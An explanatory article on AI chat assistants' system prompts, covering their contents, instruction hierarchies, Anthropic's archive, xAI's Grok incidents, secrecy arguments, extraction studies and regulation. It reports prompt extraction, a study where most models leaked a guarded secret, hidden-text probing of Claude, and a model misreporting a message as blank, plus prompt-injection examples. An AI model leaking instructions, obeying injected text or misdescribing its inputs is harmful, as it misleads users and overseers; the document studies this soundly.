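# Published system prompts of AI chat assistants: what they reveal about vendors' design choices, and how much product information they should hold

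## What is a system prompt, and what else does an assistant read before it answers?

A system prompt is the standing text that the company running an AI assistant gives the language model before the user's first message. Users do not normally see it. *System Prompts*, the public archive of Claude's maker, Anthropic, says the company uses the prompt to supply current information, such as today's date, and to encourage habits, such as formatting code in Markdown (a plain-text way of marking headings, lists and code).

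Companies write system prompts mostly in ordinary prose, so anyone who gets hold of one can read it. A published prompt is one the company has released. Outsiders also extract prompts from running products and post them online. These extracted prompts are often called leaks, and their accuracy is uncertain. Many prompts now include product information, which describes the vendor's own models, apps, settings and support pages.

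### A prompt of 114 words

One of the first system prompts that Anthropic released, for the small, fast model Claude Haiku 3, is short enough to go through in full. The developer Flavio counted 114 words in it (*What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*). Anthropic published it in August 2024 with the prompts of two larger models, all dated 12 July 2024, as the software developer Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes*.

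Anthropic's prompt is seven sentences long. The first gives the assistant's name and maker. The next gives the date, which the app's software fills in at the start of each chat. The prompt then states the month in which the model's knowledge ends and tells the assistant to answer as a "highly informed individual from August 2023" would when talking to someone today. The rest covers answer length (short for simple questions, thorough for complex ones), the tasks the assistant is "happy to help with", and the use of Markdown for code, and tells the assistant not to mention any of this unless it is relevant to the user's question.

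The Haiku 3 prompt names the model's maker but gives no other product information, such as a list of other models, prices or a support address. It also has no safety rules, so any refusals came from the model's training or from checks outside the model. Later prompts added both product information and safety rules, and by July 2026 the Claude Opus 5 prompt was about 3,200 words long by Flavio's count.

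Models process text in units called tokens, and vendors bill developers by the token. The usual rule of thumb is three quarters of an English word per token, so the Haiku 3 prompt is about 150 tokens. The ratio depends on the model. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, gives about 0.555 words per token for recent Claude models, which makes the Opus 5 prompt roughly 5,800 tokens.

### Following one message

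Suppose that on 10 November 2026 someone opens the Claude app with Opus 5 selected and types "Is there a newer Claude than this one?" The model receives far more than that question. In approximate order, it gets:

1. Tool definitions. A tool is a function that the model can call, and the definition covers what the function does, what inputs it takes and when to use it. Anthropic's *Define tools* uses a weather function as its example, with the name `get_weather`, a one-line description, and two inputs: a city and an optional unit of temperature. The model never runs the function. It outputs a request, and the app's software runs the function and returns the result. For the question about newer models, the useful tool would be web search, if the user has switched it on.

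2. The core system prompt. In the version dated 9 November, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) (the prompt itself is in English) lists the most recent public models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The user's answer is already here.

3. An index of skills. A skill is a folder of instructions and files for one kind of job, such as deploying a website. The index holds only the folder's name and a short description, and the model opens the folder if the task calls for it.

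4. Memory and user preferences. The Claude app can generate notes from past chats, and users can record lasting wishes about tone or format, for instance a preference for metric units.

5. The conversation so far. In a new chat this is empty. After that it grows with every exchange, because the app sends the earlier messages again along with each new one.

6. The user's message, which here is eight words long.

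7. Inserted reminders. Anthropic's software can add a warning when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags something, or when some other condition is met. The Opus 5 prompt names six such reminders. One of them, meant for long conversations, goes into the user's own message, where the user did not write it. Since users can also type text that imitates a reminder, the prompt includes an instruction to treat such passages with caution.

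The order varies by product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the index of skills appears inside the conversation, according to Anthropic's developer guide. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) describes the order in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A system message that OpenAI's server controls comes first, followed by the tool definitions, the instructions that ship with Codex, some context about the user's computer and permissions, and finally the user's request.

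All of this, plus the answer the model is writing, has to fit in the context window, which is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Opus 5 has a window of one million tokens, so a system prompt of 5,800 tokens fills about 0.6 percent of it. Older Claude models have windows of 200,000 tokens, which Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates at about 500 pages. When a chat gets too long for the window, an app may drop the oldest messages.

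Prompt caching stores the processed form of the opening text that is sent with every message, so the model doesn't have to process it afresh each time. At the list prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. A system prompt of 6,000 tokens therefore costs 2.4 cents to process normally and 0.12 cents to reuse, after a first request that costs 3 cents because storing carries a surcharge. By default, the stored copy expires after five minutes without use. Reuse requires an exact match from the beginning of the text, so if a line near the top changes, the model has to process everything after it again. Vendors therefore have a reason to put fixed text first and changeable text last. Caching lowers cost and shortens processing time, but the cached tokens still take up their full space in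 the context window.

### Whose instructions count for more

Instructions from these sources sometimes conflict, so vendors train their models to rank them by source. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, Claude treats a system message as coming from the operator (the company running the app) and a user message as coming from the end user, and the operator's text takes precedence in a conflict. Bolin gives OpenAI's order of priority as system, developer, user, then assistant. Text returned by tools ranks low in such schemes. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, a 2026 paper, illustrates why with an email that invites an assistant to share project details when the system prompt forbids sharing them outside the organisation. Models learn the ranking by training on conflicts like these. For *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025),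 researchers used Claude to rewrite half of the user prompts in a training set so that they clashed with the system prompts. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train models to reject the clashing part of a request while still helping with the rest. Trained models usually follow the ranking, but not always. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations of commercial models, calls the boundary brittle, and describes how a model can give too much weight to a lower-ranked request. The advantage of the system position can also be slight. Anthropic's guide for developers says the same instruction carries "marginally less weight" in a user message than in the system prompt.

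### Training, filters and statements of principle

A system prompt does not change the model itself and works only while it is in the context window. Training changes the model's internal numbers, so its effects persist wherever the model is used. Prompts are faster to update, since an employee can rewrite a paragraph in minutes, while a new round of training takes weeks or longer. For example, Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 dated 30 October 2026 named Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models, and the version of 9 November named Fable 5.2. Anthropic describes each model identifier since the Claude 4.6 generation as a fixed snapshot, so this update involved no retraining of Opus 5.

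Vendors need that speed because every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data covers little or nothing. For Opus 5 the date is the end of May 2026. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to two other models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Opus 5 could not have learned of this in training, so Anthropic put a short account in the prompt and stated that this notice is the model's only source of information about the events. A model can already be months past its cutoff when it is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a release date of 9 June 2026 and a cutoff in January.

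A system prompt is quick to edit, but it controls a model's behaviour less reliably than code does. Flavio points out that a model can misinterpret a sentence in its prompt, or stop following an early rule when a later message shifts its focus. Flavio advises putting any limit that must always hold into code. An instruction to ask before deleting data is useful, but the delete function should still require approval.

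Some of those firmer limits are filters that run separately from the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it added safeguards that send queries on some topics to a different model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Opus 5's system prompt describes this rerouting so that the model can answer users who wonder why the model they picked did not reply. Anthropic says rerouting happens in under 5 percent of sessions on average and affects some harmless requests. Someone who read only Fable 5's system prompt could easily mistake the filter's decisions for the model's own.

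Vendors also publish general statements of how their models should behave, which are easy to confuse with system prompts. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Both guide training. Anthropic reports, for example, that it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 aiming to match the values in the constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of the models' current behavior, and written mainly for human readers. The Spec covers the model but leaves out much of the product around it, including memory, custom instructions and monitoring. A system prompt, by contrast, is part of what the model receives. The Spec does contain one promise about system prompts, which is that OpenAI will never use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to deliberately compromise objectivity.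 Outsiders can check that promise directly only if they can read the system messages.

### One model in several products

Anthropic sells the same models through its chat app, through Claude Code and through an API, a programming interface that lets other companies' software send requests directly to a model. A user who moves between them may notice differences in tone, caution and knowledge, and much of that comes from the text the model reads along with the user's message. The published chat prompts do not apply to the API, where developers can write their own system prompt or use none. If the question about a newer Claude came in through the API with no system prompt and no search tool, Opus 5 would have to rely on its training, which predates Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. It might well get the question wrong, even though the same model answers it correctly in the app.

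Rules can also differ between the chat app and the API. Under the chat prompt for Opus 5, the assistant may not work on malicious code, even for education, and must explain that claude.ai does not permit it. When a security company uses the model through the API, the model does not receive that instruction, although its training and any outside filters still apply. The context window can also differ in size, as with Claude Fable 5, which has a million tokens through the API and half that in the chat app.

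Most of Claude Code's system prompt is guidance on programming. Anthropic offers developers the same text as a starting point for their own agents (programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools). For tasks other than coding, it suggests they write their own prompt, because the programming advice would compete with the instructions they need. Developers who don't choose a prompt get a minimal one that covers tool use and omits Claude Code's security and safety instructions.

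A developer who writes a custom prompt does not control everything the model receives. Anthropic's software can insert a project's instruction file, the index of skills, or a note that a file has changed on disk. It can also add an instruction to credit Claude in each commit (a saved change to the code), which may contradict the developer's own rules for commit messages. These insertions do not appear in the stream of messages returned to the developer's program, so the developer has to log the raw requests to see everything the model received.

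## Who publishes system prompts, and why do others keep them secret?

A developer can log the raw requests that a program sends to a model, but someone using a chat app can see its system prompt only if the company publishes it or outsiders extract it. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps and keeps the published record up to date. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did the same for a few months in 2025. Most other large AI companies publish little or nothing.

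### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic opened its archive of Claude's system prompts on 26 August 2024, when its employee Alex Albert announced on X that the company would log changes to the default prompts on claude.ai and in its mobile apps. Albert gave no reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* (2024). Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell had already publicly explained Claude's system prompt in detail that March (Willison, 2024).

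By August 2026 Anthropic's index listed 29 dated prompts for 17 models, the oldest from 12 July 2024. On 2 September 2026, Willison found that Anthropic had split the archive, previously a single page, into an index and one page per model (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). Each page is also available as plain Markdown, so versions are easy to compare with software. Willison keeps a copy on GitHub, a site where programmers store and compare files, and a program there summarises what changed.

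The archive covers only the chat apps. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, and the published chat prompts omit the text that the app adds for particular tools and features.

### Grok and the "white genocide" replies

xAI began publishing after an embarrassing failure. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok started telling users of X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else entirely. In a statement that The Decoder (2025) dates to 16 May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February. The May change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's internal policies, according to the statement as IT-Online quotes it. xAI did not release the altered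 text or name the person responsible. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out.

xAI promised new checks on prompt edits and said it would post Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change and comment on it. By November 2025 the repository held prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, for the Grok bot on X and for a feature that explains posts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). It also held the short texts that xAI adds to the start of API requests.

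Within two months of xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts, the public record was incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages. When xAI explained why, it quoted a prompt line that encouraged Grok not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line in the published history. He called xAI's manual updates inadequate and suggested that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

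xAI no longer seems to maintain the repository. In September 2026 xAI's own project list on GitHub gave 18 November 2025 as the date of its last update, while several of the company's other projects had changed within the previous few weeks. This probably explains why two observers described xAI so differently in spring 2026. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, counts xAI among the companies that provide their prompts. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish prompts for its chat products. The old Grok prompts are still online, but outsiders cannot tell how closely they match the ones now running.

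### What the other companies do

For most other companies, the evidence comes from outside assessments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai disclosed no system prompts for their leading products. Chan found the same for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March 2026. The institute's comparison did not cover Microsoft or the French company Mistral.

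Meta and DeepSeek are partial exceptions because they released the weights (the internal numbers) of their frontier models, so anyone who runs one of these models can write its system prompt. However, the Future of Life Institute noted in its July 2025 edition that neither company disclosed the prompt for its own hosted service.

OpenAI is more open about its coding agent than about ChatGPT. The instructions that ship with Codex are public, and Willison posted an extract from the GPT-5.5 version in April 2026. But in August 2025, he described a hidden prompt that OpenAI places ahead of developers' own instructions in its API (Willison, 2025). He could find no official documentation for it and, as a paying developer, wanted to know everything the model receives.

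Microsoft publishes system prompt templates for customers who build apps on its Azure cloud service. The 17 templates collected in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) average 616 characters. They are suggestions for other companies' products and do not reveal the prompt behind Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant.

Neumann and colleagues write that most platforms also instruct the model itself to keep the prompt secret, although they give no count. They cite Microsoft workshop material that describes the model's instructions as "confidential and permanent" and advises developers to have it "respectfully decline" requests for them. Their software analysis of 1,107 prompts for custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a single purpose) also found confidentiality to be a recurring theme. Such instructions often fail. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt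 Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) got 296 of 363 models to reveal a random code that a test prompt had ordered them to protect.

### The case for publishing

Publishing a system prompt helps users tell whether a behaviour comes from the company's rules or from the model itself. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not identify people in photos, and its published prompt instructed it to respond as if it were "completely face blind". The refusal was therefore at least partly a policy, though a user who had not seen the prompt might have assumed that the model could not recognise faces. Willison wondered whether the same models might do better with faces through the API, where that prompt did not apply. A user who knows about the rule can stop rewording the request and try another tool.

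A system prompt shows what the company asked the model to do, but it is an imperfect guide to behaviour, because models do not always follow it, and training and filters add other rules. Readers have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

A second argument for publishing is that outsiders could catch a company quietly steering its assistant's answers. Grok, an example people often cite, supports this only in part, because users noticed its strange replies before xAI published its prompts. The July incident exposed another weakness, since a company can leave a line out of the public copy, by accident or on purpose. Publishing still makes deception riskier, because someone may extract the running prompt and find that it differs from the public copy. Chan suggests that EU regulators make this comparison themselves.

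Extraction is also an argument for publishing, because if the text is going to get out anyway, the company might as well release an accurate copy. In July 2025 the most popular GitHub collection that Neumann and colleagues used had about 65,900 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. A defender of secrecy can answer that imperfect protection still has some value, since extraction takes effort, the result may contain errors, and the company may have changed the prompt since. But these obstacles hinder ordinary users most, because a rival or a determined attacker has more reason to spend time getting past them.

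### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is security, because a prompt that spells out what the assistant must refuse also gives attackers a list of rules to study. The usual answer comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. In a passage quoted by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, OWASP says that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not rely on it as a security control. A company that follows this advice puts its important limits into training, code and separate filters, so it loses much less by publishing its prompt. Both xAI and Anthropic have released prompts that contain refusal rules. Grok 4's, for example, ruled out help with ransomware. Where the exact wording of a rule would really help an attacker, the company could withhold that passage and mark the gap.

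Vendors might also keep a prompt secret because it took a lot of work to write and rivals could copy it. However, rivals can already copy extracted prompts, and text written for one model may not suit another; Anthropic publishes a separate prompt for each of its models. xAI went further and released Grok's prompts under a licence that permits reuse. The worry about copying is more plausible for specialised products such as coding agents, whose value depends heavily on detailed instructions about tools, although OpenAI publishes the instructions for its coding agent, Codex.

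Companies may also fear that critics will quote single lines out of context. In one published prompt, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". A journalist could easily leave that condition out of a headline. Explanations like Askell's make such misreadings less likely, but extracted prompts come with no explanation. The critics may also be right to object, since xAI itself deleted the Grok line on 9 July 2025.

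### What 109 users wanted to see

Neumann and colleagues studied both the prompts and the people affected by them. They first coded 41 system prompts by hand, line by line: nine from Anthropic, four from xAI, the 17 Azure templates, and 11 from open-source projects whose text they could verify. They grouped the results into seven themes, then used software to refine the themes on 1,309 prompts, most of them for custom GPTs. Only 13 of the 41 hand-coded prompts came from companies that publish the prompts of their own assistants, so that sample is weaker evidence about commercial chat assistants than its size suggests.

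The researchers recruited 109 English speakers for the survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants came from 19 countries, more than half of them from the United Kingdom and the United States, and all had used conversational AI before. About two thirds had a university degree. Only 12 percent had been completely unaware that system prompts exist.

About 68 percent of participants said they wanted some insight into system prompts, and 21 percent said it depended on the situation. Several mentioned legal, medical or financial advice as cases where they would want to look. Eleven percent wanted no disclosure. Across all the settings in the survey, participants chose the complete prompt 27 percent of the time and a summary 23 percent of the time. The full text was most popular on a settings page, while a summary was the favourite at first use and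 at the start of a new chat. Some of these groups were small, and only 28 people, for example, wanted information at the start of a new chat.

Participants who wanted to hear about particular topics most often picked safety and compliance rules or response quality, each with about 20 percent of choices. Technical information about tools and the operating environment came last, at just under 8 percent. Anthropic's archive matches these preferences reasonably well, since it includes the general rules on behaviour and leaves out much of the text about tools. However, some of the missing blocks also contain rules on behaviour, such as when Claude may end a conversation.

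The researchers also asked participants whether eight general arguments against disclosure were valid. More than 90 percent accepted at least one. The most widely accepted concerned security risks (73 percent), misuse (57 percent) and the use of prompts as political ammunition (40 percent). The least accepted concerned companies' legal liability and brands. Most participants therefore wanted disclosure even though they accepted that it carries risks. However, it is easy to say yes to more information in a survey, and the study did not measure whether people would read a prompt of several thousand words.

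### What governments ask for

Neumann and colleagues refer to government mandates that require vendors to disclose system prompts, but the American rules are weaker. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the order's requirement for openness about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents (Federal Register, 2025).

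The Office of Management and Budget's procurement guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed on 11 December 2025. It requires agencies to ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report biased outputs. System prompts appear in a second, optional tier, for agencies that decide they need more information about a particular model. These agencies can ask for the instructions on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and can ask a reseller about any system prompt it has added. The text goes to the agency, and the memo does not require anyone to publish it.

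Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on applying the memo, which covers all new orders for language models. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The European Union asks for system prompts more directly, through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to describe in a report how they intend a model to behave, including its system prompt. The European Commission says this part of the code is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that do not sign still have to explain how they meet the Act's requirements, and Chan expects regulators to use the code as the benchmark.

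The measure refers to "the system prompt", although one model can have several. Chan argues that a company should submit the prompts for all its own products that use the model, including the web app, the mobile apps and the API, because a single prompt could mislead regulators. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer to a political question, but its API prompt lacked that instruction. Chan also thinks the submitted text has to match the one in use, so companies would have to report later edits. The reports go to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, so a company can comply without showing users its prompts.

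## What do system prompts contain, and how complete are the published versions?

Anthropic describes the texts in its archive as "core system prompts". Its chat apps add more text that the company does not publish, including the tool definitions. Readers have to rely on extracted prompts to learn what this text contains. Volunteers have collected hundreds of these prompts, and for a few Claude models readers can now compare a published version with an extracted one.

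### What 407 prompts contain

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four volunteer-maintained GitHub collections of system prompts, gathered between 17 June and 11 July 2026, into a set of 407 texts from 62 vendors. Anthropic had published 31 of the texts, and the other 376 were either extracted or users' attempts to reconstruct a prompt. The researchers excluded files that held only tool definitions in code and the manuals that ship with Claude Code, so their figures may understate how much text about tools the models receive.

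Volunteers often post the same prompt in more than one collection, so the researchers looked for copies. They broke each text into overlapping sequences of five words and, for every two files from the same vendor, divided the number of sequences the files shared by the number that appeared in either. They counted files that scored 0.85 or more as copies, unless the filenames named different models. They made this exception because two Claude prompts from the same day can score 0.97 yet belong to different models. They found 29 groups of copies covering 66 files, which leaves 370 distinct texts. They kept the copies in their main counts and treated agreement between collections as a sign that a text was accurate.

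The 155 files for chat assistants average 5,630 words, the 108 for coding agents average 3,878, and 99 narrower texts, such as the instructions for a voice mode, average 1,368. The remaining files are for autonomous agents, app builders and search assistants. Lengths vary widely within each group. Among chat assistants, the standard deviation is 7,114 words, more than the average.

The researchers wrote a program that splits each prompt into blocks of about a paragraph and counts every word in a block towards the category whose keywords the block matches best. A long paragraph on web search that ends with a sentence about self-harm would therefore count entirely as text about tools. By this method, 58.0 percent of the words concern tools and procedures, 12.4 percent formatting and style, 7.4 percent memory and context, 5.4 percent safety policy, 2.9 percent identity and persona, and 2.1 percent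 legal matters. Only 0.2 percent concern prompt injection, in which text from a web page or an email is disguised as an instruction. The remaining 11.7 percent fit none of the categories. In prompts for coding agents and autonomous agents, more than 80 percent of the words concern tools.

The most forceful wording follows a similar pattern. The researchers found 4,725 lines with markers such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", including 639 about tool use, 478 about editing files and code, 468 about formatting, and 56 about harmful content. A badly formed tool call fails, and vendors also train their models to refuse harmful requests, so they may see less need for emphatic instructions about harm in the prompt. The counts don't necessarily mean that vendors care more about formatting than about harm.

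Counts like these can mislead when used to compare companies' caution, because prompts differ in length. Anthropic's files mention harm-related terms 6,192 times and OpenAI's 1,042 times, a sixfold difference that comes mostly from Anthropic's prompts being much longer. Per 10,000 words, the figures are 69 for Anthropic, 66 for xAI and 37 for OpenAI.

Patsakis and colleagues also found that some vendors' prompts share wording. About 54 percent of the five-word sequences in the prompt for RooCode, a coding agent, also appear in the prompt for Cline, another coding agent, as expected given that RooCode's developers openly built it from Cline's code. The figure for Tencent's CodeBuddy is 50 percent. Anthropic's browser extension and Perplexity's browser assistant share 40 percent, mostly in passages about prompt injection, but it is unclear from the text alone whether one company copied the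 other or both followed a common convention. Many other products' prompts have similar content but almost no wording in common, probably because the products do similar jobs.

The prompts are also hard to maintain. The program found requests for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of the 407 files, though the two may apply to different situations. The prompt for Claude Cowork is 34,900 words long and contains 922 items that can go out of date, such as links, dates and version numbers. Of these, 753 are mentions of just 15 model names.

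### How firm the 58 percent is

The researchers call their figures directional, and their test of the program supports that caution. The program correctly classified 35 of 48 blocks, or 73 percent. The sample had six blocks from each category, and the program got four right for tools and four for safety policy. If a third of the words it labelled as tool text were really safety policy, which is unlikely, the split would be about 39 percent tools to 25 percent safety policy. Tools would still take up more of the text, but no longer eleven times as much. Six blocks are also too few to estimate an error rate reliably. And because the researchers scored the sample with keywords instead of having people read it, the test may repeat the program's mistakes.

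The sources are a bigger weakness. Nobody outside the vendors can verify the 376 unofficial texts, and 341 of the 407 files have no copy in another collection. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 210 files, more than half, and many of these are successive versions of the same product. The 58 percent figure therefore applies to what volunteers managed to collect and is a poor guide to the average product.

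One person also sorted the files by product type and general attitude. The breakdown by product type depends on that sorting, but the overall 58 percent does not.

An independent check of all the prompts with textstat, a standard readability program, supports the main result. The share of difficult words fell from about 30 percent in short prompts to about 15 percent in the longest ones. Long prompts grow mainly by adding plain, repetitive text, which fits the description of tool instructions.

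Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt resembles a configuration file more than a statement of values. This description fits coding agents better than chat assistants. The researchers found almost no value statements in any of the coding agents' prompts, but they classified 152 of the 155 chat prompts as taking a cautious or truth-seeking stance. Word counts are also a poor measure of importance, as the researchers acknowledge, because one sentence can decide whether an assistant answers at all, while the description of a minor tool may run to several hundred words.

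### Five Claude prompts in two versions

Anthropic publishes part of its prompts, so Patsakis and colleagues could compare five published texts with extracted texts for the same models. The last column of the table below gives the share of five-word sequences in the published text that appear in the extracted one.

| Claude model | Published words | Extracted words | Ratio | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
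| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 5.0 | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 8.1 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 5.8 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 7.4 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 6.6 | 76% |

On average, safety policy makes up 34.5 percent of the published text and 8.9 percent of the extracted text, while tools and procedures make up 17.1 percent of the published text and 57.2 percent of the extracted text.

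Safety policy makes up a smaller percentage of the extracted prompts because they contain much more text about tools, not because they contain less about safety. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,060 words of safety policy in a published prompt and 1,800 in an extracted one, while text about tools rises from about 530 words to 11,600.

The part of the system prompt that Anthropic chose to publish is the part that most resembles a code of conduct, so someone who reads only that part can easily take it for a statement of values. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), whose prompt is in English despite the German title, has long passages on child safety, self-harm, weapons and copyrighted characters. It gives only brief advice on tools, such as that Claude should send the user a short update every couple of tool calls and state the answer after the last one. A reader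 would learn a lot about Anthropic's concerns but very little about how the assistant searches the web or creates a file.

For four of the five models, the overlap is between 76 and 94 percent. This is good evidence that Anthropic's public text is part of what the models receive, but weaker evidence about the other 17,000 words, because they have no published counterpart. A volunteer could also have raised the overlap by using the public text to fill gaps in an extraction.

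Sonnet 4.6 is the exception, at 38 percent. Patsakis and colleagues flag the figure without explaining it. The two texts may come from different dates, or the wording may have changed during extraction.

The Fable 5 pair has a different problem, which is that the researchers may have had an incomplete copy of the published prompt. Flavio counted 3,283 words in it, about 600 more than Patsakis and colleagues did, although their counts match for Opus 4.7 and differ by only six words for Opus 4.8. The paper also gives 28 May 2026 as the latest date of its official texts, but Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Using Flavio's count lowers the Fable 5 ratio from 6.5 to 5.3, which does not change the overall finding.

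All five pairs come from Anthropic because none of the four collections has a comparable archive from another vendor. The published Grok prompts might have allowed a similar comparison, but these data don't show the balance at OpenAI or Google.

### An earlier count, from May 2025

In early May 2025, Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who maintains one of the four collections, extracted a Claude prompt of 16,739 words. The prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT had 2,218 words. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, went through the Claude prompt section by section and estimated that nearly 80 percent of it already dealt with tools.

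The Claude prompt defined 14 tools. The description of web search was just "Search the web", while the one for searching Google Drive was more than 1,700 words long. Other parts of the prompt gave further instructions about the same tools, such as repeated reminders not to search for things that Claude already knows. Breunig suggested that the definitions hold what any program needs to use a tool and the separate instructions hold what applies only in the chat app, so Anthropic can reuse the definitions in other products without changing them.

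General rules of behaviour came at the end. Breunig remarked that most people picture this part when they think of a system prompt, and it is also the part that Anthropic's archive covers.

The 80 percent figure is higher than the 57.2 percent in the five later extractions, but the methods differ too much for the comparison to show a decline. Breunig read the text and counted everything about tool use, including rules for citing search results. A keyword program could well classify those rules as formatting.

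### From 350 words to 3,200

Anthropic's published prompts have grown about ninefold since 2024, measured from the first to the last large model in Flavio's count. The change was less regular across the versions in between.

| Date | Words (approximate) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 350 | Opus 3 |
| July 2024 | 962 | Sonnet 3.5 |
| November 2024 | 4,112 | Sonnet 3.5 |
| May 2025 | 1,706 | Opus 4 |
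| April 2026 | 3,678 | Opus 4.7 |
| May 2026 | 3,350 | Opus 4.8 |
| July 2026 | 3,227 | Opus 5 |

The November 2024 peak is misleading because that entry contains two similar sets of instructions, one for text-only chats and one for chats with images. A single conversation probably used about half of it. The later declines are real, since Anthropic removes rules as well as adding them and, as Flavio notes, has moved some of the work into tools. A prompt's length can also change without a new model. By 9 November 2026, Anthropic had added passages to the Opus 5 prompt on children's medicine doses, plain writing and help with deciding how to vote, and the prompt was about a quarter longer than in July.

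When Anthropic moves an instruction from the core prompt into a tool definition, the published text gets shorter, but the model may receive just as much text as before, or more. The published word count is therefore a poor measure of how much Anthropic tells its models. Readers can estimate the total only from the extracted texts, which vary in reliability.

### How reliable extracted texts are

People usually extract a prompt by persuading the model to print it, so the text they post is the model's output. In April 2026, Willison asked Claude to list its tools with an exact copy of each description (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). Claude named 23 tools, including ones for sports data, recipes and maps. Willison considers these descriptions arguably more important than the published prompt for anyone who wants to use the app fully. But a model asked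 for an exact copy can still summarise a long passage, skip a repeated one, or fill a gap with something plausible.

A model's account of what it has received can also be wrong. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a test by Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for extracting prompts. Pliny hid an English sentence about liking turtles in a tag that the web app attaches to each message. Claude Fable 5.2 twice replied that the message was blank. When Pliny then asked it to guess Pliny's favourite animal, it answered "turtle", so it had evidently processed the sentence. This is a single anecdote, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's description of its own prompt as a transcript.

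Reported prompt lengths for the same product can differ widely. For Claude Opus 5, reports have put the extracted text at about 135,000 characters and at about 200,000. Both figures could be accurate, because the app adds blocks of text according to which features a user has switched on. The reports may also count different things, for example if both include tool definitions but only one includes skills. Without knowing the account settings and the extraction method, a reader cannot tell whether a higher figure reflects a longer prompt or a more complete extraction.

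Some of the reported lengths are consistent with each other. 凤凰网 gives about 120,000 characters for the extracted Fable 5 prompt, and Patsakis and colleagues count 17,501 words in theirs. That is about seven characters per word, which is normal for English with spaces and some code. This suggests that the two texts are similar in length, although both counts may come from the same extraction.

Comparing extracted prompts over time is riskier. Patsakis and colleagues found that Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words between consecutive published prompts for the Sonnet models, and 1,424 for the Opus models. In a series of extracted Claude prompts, the average was 15,049 words. Longer texts have more words to change, but the extracted Claude prompts in the five pairs were only about 6.6 times as long as the published ones, while the number of words changed was more than ten times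 as large. Some of the difference probably arises because one extraction captures a block that the previous one missed. The researchers advise against reading such a series as a product's history.

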